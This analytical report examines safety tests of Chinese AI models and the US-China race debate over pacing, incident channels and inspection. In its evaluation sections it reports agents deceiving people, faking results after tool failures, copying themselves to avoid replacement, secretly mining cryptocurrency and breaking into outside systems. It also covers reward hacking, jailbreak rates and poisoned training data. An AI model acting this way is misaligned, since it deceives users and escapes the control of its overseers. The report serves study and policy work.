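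*AI Safety in China #24* reports that people without expert knowledge got working attack code from the models in 32.7% of attempts, and that 9.5% of the outputs could have done real harm without changes. The models rejected fewer than 40% of the more advanced attacks on their safeguards. They resisted 53.7% of requests to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose.

These results are poor, and CAICT has no obvious reason to embarrass Chinese companies. But it tested no American models, so the results don't show that Chinese coding models were worse than American ones. Nine of the 15 models came from Alibaba, so the overall averages also reflect Qwen more than DeepSeek.

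CAICT warned that coding models could make autonomous, large-scale cyber attacks possible. PACEbench, a test from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two other Chinese institutions, reported less alarming results. Seven frontier models attacked simulated systems and exploited some single flaws, but they did much worse on networks of several machines, and none got past real defences such as a web application firewall, which filters traffic to a website. The two results are compatible, because CAICT mainly measured whether a model would write harmful code, while PACEbench measured whether it could complete an attack. Models have also improved since, and by July 2026 Kimi K3 could occasionally complete an attack on an undefended simulated network.

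CAICT and Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, found sensitive material in 6% of the reasoning processes of R1, a reasoning model. If a service shows users the model's reasoning but filters only its final answers, users could see this material. CAICT also reported that an unnamed Chinese reasoning model from 2025 produced three times as much harmful content when testers tried to manipulate it.

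### Deception in controlled experiments

Reuters reviewed more than 200 documents and found at least 20 studies since 2025 in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, copied themselves or tested the limits of their permissions, according to The Straits Times' *China’s AI agents can lie and scheme*. Most cases came from controlled experiments, many designed to provoke such behaviour. Reuters found no evidence that a Chinese agent had escaped to the wider internet on its own or evaded a shutdown.

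The AZB's *Chinese AI Agents Show Deception and Safety Risks in Tests* describes an experiment in which agents competed for a fictional customer's contract. The agents made false claims in 88% of sessions with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Preview, 88% with Moonshot's Kimi-K2 and 84% with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Deception rose by 12 to 20 percentage points after the researchers let the agents learn from earlier rounds. The rates above may already include this rise, since adding 20 points to even the lowest of them would give more than 100%. American models in the same experiment behaved similarly.

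Another team gave 11 agents, built on Chinese or American models, tasks with broken tools or missing files. Some of the agents simulated results or fabricated files instead of reporting the failure. This differs from ordinary hallucination because the agents had information showing that the task had failed.

In March 2025, researchers at Fudan University reported that an agent running on Qwen2.5-72B copied itself to another computing environment after receiving information that it might be replaced. An agent would still need to do much more to survive outside a laboratory. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, covers tests of five leading models on the skills that self-replication requires. The models were best at early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep their access.

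The behavior of ROME, an agent linked to Alibaba, is more worrying because nobody was trying to provoke it. Its developers noticed an unexpected connection to an outside machine and found that the agent had diverted computing power to cryptocurrency mining. Security systems detected and stopped the activity.

Training may make some of this hard to avoid. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. Alibaba's Qwen team, in a June paper quoted by Colville, called it an "inevitable consequence" of optimising towards an imperfect objective. Colville found no Chinese paper that disclosed an agent breaking out of a properly secured test environment, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face. Chinese companies do not have to publish such incidents, so the lack of disclosures is weak evidence that none occurred.

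Chinese researchers are studying these problems too. In the Shanghai AI Laboratory's first tests, in 2025, no model crossed any of the lab's red lines. The lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) added experiments on self-replication with limited resources and on agents that become less safe as they expand their own memory and tools. The researchers also proposed and tested ways to reduce these risks.

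Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told Reuters that these are the same warning signs American laboratories see, in less capable systems. The experiments support his view, and individual models can differ more than the two countries do. On a test in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

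### The "Red Lines" assessment

Remler, a former AI adviser at the US State Department, argues that Washington should judge Chinese models by what they can do, regardless of how far they trail American ones. A model that can run a cyber attack is dangerous even if a better one exists. His June 2026 assessment covers seven developers, but the summary lists Baidu where the main text has ByteDance.

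| Danger | Main evidence | Remler's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attacks | R1, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2 Thinking solve simple hacking tasks but need human help with complex ones | Can already help with individual stages |
| Biological weapons | R1 scored 38.6% on virology questions, against a human average of 22.6% | Concerning but uncertain |
| Military use | Coding scores, procurement records and university patents | Good enough for some planning and intelligence work |
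| Influence campaigns | Leaked documents on a DeepSeek-powered system used in Hong Kong and Taiwan | Already in use |

The evidence on influence campaigns comes from actual use, while most of the other evidence comes from tests. Coding scores in particular are a weak guide to military value, and Remler himself describes practical obstacles such as old software and jammed sensors. His cyber forecast is better supported. Using data up to April, he expected that Chinese models could begin to speed up cyberattacks significantly during 2026, and Kimi K3's results in July point in that direction.

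A high score on written biology questions doesn't show that a model could help someone make a weapon, and Remler notes that the most rigorous studies of this risk left out Chinese models. His figures on refusals are more troubling. When Tencent moved to reasoning models, the share of harmful biological questions its models refused fell from 98% to 6%. ByteDance's fell from 96% to 7%, and MiniMax's from 34% to less than 1%. The rates recovered only after public benchmarks had exposed the problem. Remler takes this as a sign that developers patch their models to improve published scores, but it also suggests that publishing scores can lead developers to fix safeguards.

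Some of his conclusions go beyond his evidence. He writes that Chinese developers "have done nothing" about biological risks, shortly after reporting that Qwen3 and Kimi K2 Thinking refuse most harmful questions. He also says R1 refused harmful cyber requests less than half as often as Claude Opus 4.5 "despite matching" its technical capabilities, but his chart shows Opus 4.5 is far better than R1 at hacking.

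The assessment concentrates on dangers that stem from Communist Party rule and affect American security. It largely leaves out autonomous misbehaviour because that is not unique to Chinese systems, so it offers little information about the deception experiments. It also uses American models mainly as a baseline and does not evaluate how dangerous they are. A government in Southeast Asia choosing between Qwen and Claude would want to know the dangers of both models, including autonomous misbehaviour, and the risk of depending on either country.

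### What open weights change

When someone misuses a hosted model, the company that runs it can notice and cut them off. Anthropic detected a group, probably Chinese, using Claude for an almost fully automated hacking campaign, and OpenAI has banned accounts that planned influence operations. DeepSeek cannot detect or stop misuse of a copy of its model running on someone else's computer, and it cannot recall the copy or replace it with a safer version.

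Users can remove an open model's safeguards, so a refusal score describes the model only as its developer released it. For a determined attacker, the model's capabilities matter more than its refusal training. An evaluator who gives an open model full credit for its refusals will therefore underestimate the danger.

Western open models have the same weakness. In November 2026, Gray Swan held a public competition in which people tried to break the safeguards of 24 models. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, from the American company Nvidia, was the easiest to break. Attempts on it succeeded 11.4% of the time, compared with 0.3% for the most resistant model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra. If attempts were independent, someone who tried ten times would have a 70% chance of breaking Nemotron and a 3% chance of breaking Terra.

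Closed models are not secure by default either. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that attackers given ten attempts could get past models' safeguards about half the time. But the best defences are improving quickly. UK AISI's experts needed about 40 times as much effort to break one model as to break an earlier one, although the institute cautions that progress has not been universal.

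Open weights also help safety researchers. CAISI ran the models on its own computers, so it knew that the censorship it measured came from the models and not from a filter in a Chinese app. Researchers can also repeat an experiment on exactly the same model years later, which is often impossible with a hosted model. Cheap access may be one reason so many deception studies use Qwen. If so, the number of studies exaggerates how badly Chinese models behave compared with others.

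Inspecting a model's weights has limits, however, because they are billions of numbers that nobody can read directly. Someone who secretly adds malicious examples to the training data can create a behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. The *International AI Safety Report* cites research suggesting that such attacks need relatively few resources, whatever the size of the model.

### Why the tests disagree

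Some disagreements arise because evaluators test different things under the same name. "DeepSeek" can mean the company's app, its API, a copy on an American cloud service or weights on a researcher's own machine. The app may have extra filters, and Remler notes that API customers cannot verify which model they are using. Running the model on an American server avoids any filters in the app but not the behavior the developer trained into the weights. Researchers who used DeepSeek-V3 through Microsoft's cloud still got censored answers about Taiwan and Tiananmen Square.

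Test results can also go out of date within months, as R1's censorship scores and Tencent's refusal rates did. Anyone quoting a test should therefore give the exact model version and the language used. R1 scored ten times as high for Party talking points in Mandarin as in English, so an evaluator who tested only in English would have missed most of the censorship.

Evaluators' interests affect which questions they ask. CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department, measures how often models repeat Chinese Communist Party talking points. CAICT works under a Chinese ministry that promotes the country's AI industry. CAICT acknowledges in its report that foreign evaluations emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. These interests don't make the measurements wrong, and CAICT's criticism of Chinese coding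 models is more credible because it goes against the ministry's interest in promoting the industry.

Chinese and US evaluators can score the same behaviour in opposite ways. Chinese academics built the ChineseSafe benchmark to test whether a model can recognise text that Chinese regulations treat as unsafe. R1 scored much higher on it than OpenAI's GPT-4o. Training a model to avoid such text can improve a developer's safety record with Chinese regulators but also lead CAISI to report more censorship.

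## Does the competition weaken safety? Models of a race and the record so far

A developer with a rival close behind has a reason to cut back on safety work, because precautions take time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this reasoning. The model separates three factors that arguments about China often conflate: the size of the lead, how much precautions slow a developer, and how much each side minds the other winning. It can't predict what OpenAI or DeepSeek will do.

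### A narrow lead and a wide one

In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins and the rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

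Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. If every team knows every other team's capability, and the best team is ahead of the second by Δ, the leader's level of safety is

s = Δ / e,

or 1 if Δ is larger than e. For two teams with an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.1 gives a safety level of 0.2 and an 80% chance of disaster. A lead of 0.4 gives a safety level of 0.8 and a 20% chance.

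The follower's options explain the difference. With the narrow lead, a follower that lets the leader win has a 0.2 probability of getting 0.5, which is worth 0.1. To win, it would have to cut its own safety level to just below 0.1, which would be worth no more. But if the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the follower could win with a level just under 0.4. Winning would then be worth almost 0.4 to the follower, compared with 0.25 for staying behind. The leader can foresee this, so it takes fewer precautions than it would like.

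The model measures leads in units of the head start a team would gain by dropping all its precautions. If dropping them saved ten months, a seven-month lead would be 0.7, and a leader facing an enmity of 1 would choose a safety level of 0.7. If it saved only three months, the same lead would allow complete safety. Reducing the time that precautions take therefore helps as much as lengthening the lead.

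Some estimates suggest that safety precautions would have little effect on the race. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* assumes a tenfold American advantage in compute and estimates that concrete safety demands would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%. A 2% loss would reduce that advantage to 9.8-fold. The estimate doesn't cover a long pause, which the essay treats separately because most people who discuss one want China to pause too.

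### Why more information can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams can be safer when they know less. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. The larger μ is, the more ability matters relative to cutting corners. The table gives the chance of a disaster with two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Enmity and maximum capability | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
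|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risks, and so does a leader that knows its rival is close. Teams that know nothing can't react to either fact, and in the model complete ignorance is always safest. The second row shows an exception to the wider pattern: when enmity is low and capability matters little, teams that know everything are safer than teams that know only their own position.

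This result would be awkward for organisations such as Epoch AI and CAISI, which publish how close Chinese models are to American ones. But the teams in the race model are either ignorant or perfectly informed, never mistaken. If American developers believe China is closer than it is, accurate test results could make them more careful.

Other assumptions of the race model fit the two countries' developers badly. It has one finish line, whereas real companies release a new AI model every few months and earn money from each. In the race model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, and anyone can misuse the open weights of an AI model that is behind the frontier. The race model also treats developers' capabilities as independent, although Chinese developers learn from American papers and, according to Anthropic and OpenAI,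 from the outputs of American AI models. Precautions also don't always hold a company back commercially, since customers have little use for an agent that fakes its results.

### Amodei's limit on slowing down

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts that competition can lead companies to neglect safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that developers should now slow down because AI has begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face attack showed that a large group of agents can act together against targets nobody gave them. He worries that within six to 12 months a similar group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

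He uses "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to make models safe and giving outside evaluators enough time to confirm it. He does not want companies to stop training. His first step is to place independent evaluators inside each company, which Anthropic promised to do even if its rivals did not. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments.

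In a passage that Qian quotes, Amodei limits the second step to a slowdown no larger than the lead that democracies' companies hold over those of authoritarian countries, above all China. If democracies slow down by more, he writes, Chinese projects will pull ahead. He concludes that democracies should keep their lead "as large as possible". *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to foreign data centres.

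The arithmetic is right if China keeps its pace when American developers slow down. Suppose the United States leads by eight points on Epoch's index and both countries gain 14 points a year, so the lead is about seven months. If American developers slow to seven points a year, China catches up after about 14 months. In that time the Americans make the progress they would normally make in seven months, so they are seven months behind their original schedule, a delay equal to their original lead.

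Amodei writes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, but most estimates from 2026 put the American lead at four to nine months. Pacing among democracies alone would therefore gain less time than he wants unless that lead grew a lot.

However, Chinese developers might also slow down if they had fewer new American models to learn from. In the same example, if their progress fell from 14 points a year to 10.5, they would need about 27 months to catch up, and the Americans could delay their own progress by almost 14 months. Nobody knows how strongly Chinese progress depends on American progress, but any dependence makes Amodei's limit less strict than it looks.

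Amodei's plan to widen the US lead could also make China more determined to win. Bauschard (2026) asks in *The Race to What?* how China would react if the United States obtained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. In the formal model, a leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity. If chip controls raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but also raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, safety would stay at 0.4, and the leader would be no more cautious.

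Pacing is only one part of Anthropic's case for a large lead. In an essay on two scenarios for 2028, the company also argues that democracies have to lead because the leaders can shape the rules and norms for AI. Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A small advantage on a frontier model might not produce military dominance, which also depends on manufacturing, energy and allies, among other things.

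### How large a lead is enough?

Qian published a reply to this view in December 2026. On a visit to Washington, several people told her that tighter controls would put the United States further ahead and make it more comfortable with pacing. She asked how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She concludes that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better", which means a slowdown would never begin.

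Qian thinks this happens because people keep finding new Chinese advantages to worry about. One is talent, since prominent researchers such as Moonshot's Yang Zhilin have returned from the United States. She replies that of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Chinese laboratories also pay roughly an eighth as much, and DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. These figures are good evidence against a general exodus, but weaker evidence about researchers who trained in China and never left, on whom DeepSeek relies heavily.

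Electricity is another supposed advantage for China, which generates about twice as much as the United States. Qian points out that industry uses almost two thirds of China's electricity and that China generates less per person. The comparison per person matters little, since a data centre needs power from a particular grid. She argues more convincingly that cheap power helps China run less efficient chips but can't replace the advanced ones it lacks.

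Qian also disputes the common expectation that surveillance and a huge population give China better training data. She argues that laboratories in both countries pretrain on much the same internet, where Chinese makes up about 1.1% of content, and that platforms such as WeChat block outside crawlers. Raw data also matters less than it did. She cites SemiAnalysis estimates that post-training rose from about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to a projected 55% by late 2026, while pretraining fell from 67% to 7%. Post-training needs specialised data, and the Chinese industry that supplies it is still young.

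The last group of worries concerns what happens after a model is built, including the popularity of open weights and the diffusion of AI through the economy. People fear that if the United States slowed down, it would lose its one clear advantage while China kept its own advantages. Diffusion could matter a great deal for productivity or military strength over a decade, but faster adoption in factories would not give DeepSeek the chips to overtake Anthropic during a slowdown of a few months.

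Qian's evidence about attitudes in Washington comes mainly from conversations, but officials' public statements are consistent with it. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, without saying how large that lead had to be.

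A government could work out how large a lead it needs by starting from the delay it wants. Suppose it wanted three months of extra testing before each major release. If estimates of the Chinese lag could be wrong by two months, and regulators needed another month to react to a surprise, a six-month lead would be enough. Officials might choose different numbers, but naming them would commit the government to slowing down when it reached the target. On current estimates, the United States may already have a six-month lead. A two-year delay would require a far larger lead, or China's agreement.

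### Anthropic's changed pledge and the pauses of 2026

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported in February that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to stop development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic can defend the change by arguing that if a careful company stops alone, a less careful one may just take its place. But if every developer adopted the same rule, only a clear leader would ever pause, so nobody would pause in a close race, much as the formal model predicts. The condition also applies to American competitors such as OpenAI, not just Chinese ones.

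American laboratories paused some work that summer. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped one type of reinforcement learning for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company halted cyber evaluations by outside testers and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

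OpenAI paused training again in September. The Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) reported that it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. Days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, after tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits.

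When the first of these pauses began, Moonshot was only about four months behind the US frontier with Kimi K3, released in July. OpenAI paused anyway, so a close Chinese rival does not rule out all restraint. A two-week pause used up about a tenth of that lead, and commentators soon described the gap as widening again.

The pauses are much weaker evidence that companies would slow down as a precaution. They came after agents had broken into real systems, when carrying on could have led to more damage, lawsuits and new regulation. They were also partial. OpenAI was selling another new model, GPT-6.1 Sol, in October, and Gray Swan has since tested GPT-6.2 Astra. No one can know how long the companies would have paused without competitors.

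### Pressure from American rivals

Most of the direct pressure on the leading developers probably comes from other American companies. On Artificial Analysis' index in late November, models from OpenAI, Google and Meta scored between Anthropic's best model and the best Chinese one. Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that two American companies dominate the frontier and that China is too far behind for a slowdown to threaten the Western lead.

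The formal model leads to the same conclusion if all rivals have the same enmity, because the leader's safety depends only on its lead over the runner-up. Suppose an American leader is 0.05 ahead of another American company and 0.4 ahead of a Chinese one. With an enmity of 0.5, the American rival limits the leader's safety to 0.1, while the Chinese rival alone would allow 0.8.

Armstrong and colleagues note that enmity could differ between teams, which can reverse the result. If the American rival's enmity were 0.1 and the Chinese rival's were 1, the American rival would allow a safety level of 0.5 and the Chinese rival 0.4. Someone who thinks China is the greatest danger to the United States could therefore agree that OpenAI is Anthropic's closest competitor and still worry more about DeepSeek.

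American companies have good financial reasons to race each other. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, blames the race on competition for market share and investors' money among a few largely unregulated companies. He also notes that Anthropic was winning that competition when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing it down. A leading company benefits from an agreement that keeps rivals from catching up, but this doesn't make Amodei's warning false.

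His rivals Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the proposal, according to Alberto, and Altman promised to admit independent evaluators too. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, but said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

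Companies would need more than goodwill to limit the pace of progress. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. The companies can reduce some of the pressure on one another alone, but to reduce the rest they need support from a government that sees China as the main competitor.

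### China as a reason not to regulate

President Trump has rejected an AI slowdown. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports his view that the United States can't afford to lose its lead because "whoever wins AI wins". In November he said he opposed any global regulation that would stifle the technology, although he also called for care. Chinese competition may weaken American safety most through government policy, because a company can respond to a rival by skipping its own tests, but a government that fears the rival may decide not to require tests from any company.

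The argument is older than Trump's current term. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the Biden administration's chip controls partly to a belief that the first country to achieve artificial general intelligence would gain irreversible dominance. It also describes defence contracts that technology companies won in those years, including a $249 million contract for the data company Scale. The companies' financial interest in the argument is a reason to examine it carefully, though it could still be correct.

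Beijing answered Amodei's essay by attacking its motives. According to Stan, the commerce ministry treated it as a Cold War script. Alberto quotes Global Times, which described the proposal as an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. The reaction is easy to understand, because Amodei asked Washington to cut off China's chip supply first and asked China to join a slowdown later.

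Chinese officials are more positive about cooperation in general. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that the foreign ministry supports talks with Washington but wants the United Nations to have a central role. When Xi Jinping met Trump in November, he said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to the state news agency Xinhua, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither statement commits Chinese companies to slow down.

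The leading Chinese developers have been much quieter, and none appears to have offered to slow down if others did. Liang Wenfeng told investors that he wants to narrow DeepSeek's gap with the Americans. A company that is behind and short of chips may see pacing as the responsibility of the companies ahead of it. A Chinese laboratory would also find it hard to endorse the proposal after the commerce ministry had condemned it.

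### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Even so, the two governments have begun to talk about AI. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November 2026. The first two meetings led to agreements that included improving communication about AI risks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

Chinese and American officials held their first AI dialogue in September, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) reports that Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng led it. The White House and the Chinese government then announced a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both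 announcements, which are almost identical, except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence", and schedules the next exchange "by" November instead of "in" November.

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He had earlier named uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups as other possible topics. These are among the dangers that Chinese regulators have covered least, so the talks could be useful even if they never address pacing.

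Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. No written statement from the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders could come to rely on a machine's recommendations under wartime pressure unless governments define which decisions people must make. A person who approves every recommendation within seconds would meet Bessent's description but exercise little control.

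In its account of the summit, China promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. United Daily News reported that the governments had set the next AI dialogue for 27 November. It is unclear what the dialogue achieved. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

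Holding the dialogue within the trade talks involves senior leaders and provides regular meetings, but also exposes the dialogue to trade disputes. The US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote use of chips in the same week as the Shenzhen summit, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The trade truce ends on 10 January 2027. If the truce collapses, a channel meant for emergencies could lose political support when relations are at their worst.

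Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the United States and China can achieve together. He told a panel that China trails the United States but is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. His remarks appear in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

### What inspectors would have to check

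An incident channel is the least demanding form of agreement because neither side has to reveal much about its best models. Paul Triolo told VOA that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to share, and appoint technical staff to share them. He suggested that an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan expects the focus to be on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

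The two thresholds would produce very different channels. Triolo's would have covered the Hugging Face attack if the target had been Chinese, while Chan's might not have, because the attack caused little damage. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted in mid-November that public statements left out who would staff the channel and what would happen after a warning. Even a good channel would depend on honesty, since a government could keep an incident secret.

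Agreements on testing would require more access. Inspectors would need to know whether a developer had tested a model before release, whether it had tested the version it released, and what it did about any bad results. Amodei's embedded evaluators would have access similar to an employee's and would examine training as well as finished models. He names METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, as a possible evaluator and compares such evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. No Chinese developer is known to have made a similar commitment.

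After release, foreign testers can run Kimi K3 on their own machines, but Chinese testers can't do the same with Claude or GPT. Access is more equal before release, because companies in both countries keep their unfinished models private. A pacing agreement would also matter most before release.

A limit on the pace of development would be the hardest to check. Inspectors could look for very large training runs by counting chips and measuring a data centre's electricity use. A secret frontier pretraining run would need a site far above the 750-chip threshold in the November chip rule. Post-training is easier to hide because developers can divide it among smaller clusters, and because in reinforcement learning the chips spend much of their time producing answers, which looks from outside like serving customers. If more than half of the leading companies' compute now goes to post-training,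 an agreement covering only pretraining would miss most of their compute.

American chip controls may make this monitoring harder. If they push Chinese developers onto Huawei chips in China, outsiders will see less of their training than they do now. However, operators of foreign data centres now have to know who their large Chinese customers are, which could help to verify an agreement.

Several institutions could do some of the inspection. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute already test Chinese models, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT have tested them for some of the same dangers. None is an obvious neutral inspector, since CAISI and CAICT serve governments with a stake in the outcome and the Shanghai laboratory builds models itself. Neither the United States nor China is likely to let the other's officials into its leading companies.

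Under a more realistic arrangement, each country's institutions would inspect that country's developers with tests both sides had agreed on. The Shanghai laboratory already uses British testing software, so the two sides would have some common methods. They could cross-check a sample of the results on open models. The arrangement would be weakest for unreleased models, because each government would have to trust the other's inspectors.

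Armstrong and colleagues propose that teams could agree to move away from the dangerous equilibrium, but they also find in their formal model that detailed knowledge of a rival's capability can raise the risk. Those inspectors could reduce that problem by reporting only whether a developer has completed the required tests and stayed within the agreed limits, without revealing how capable its next model is.
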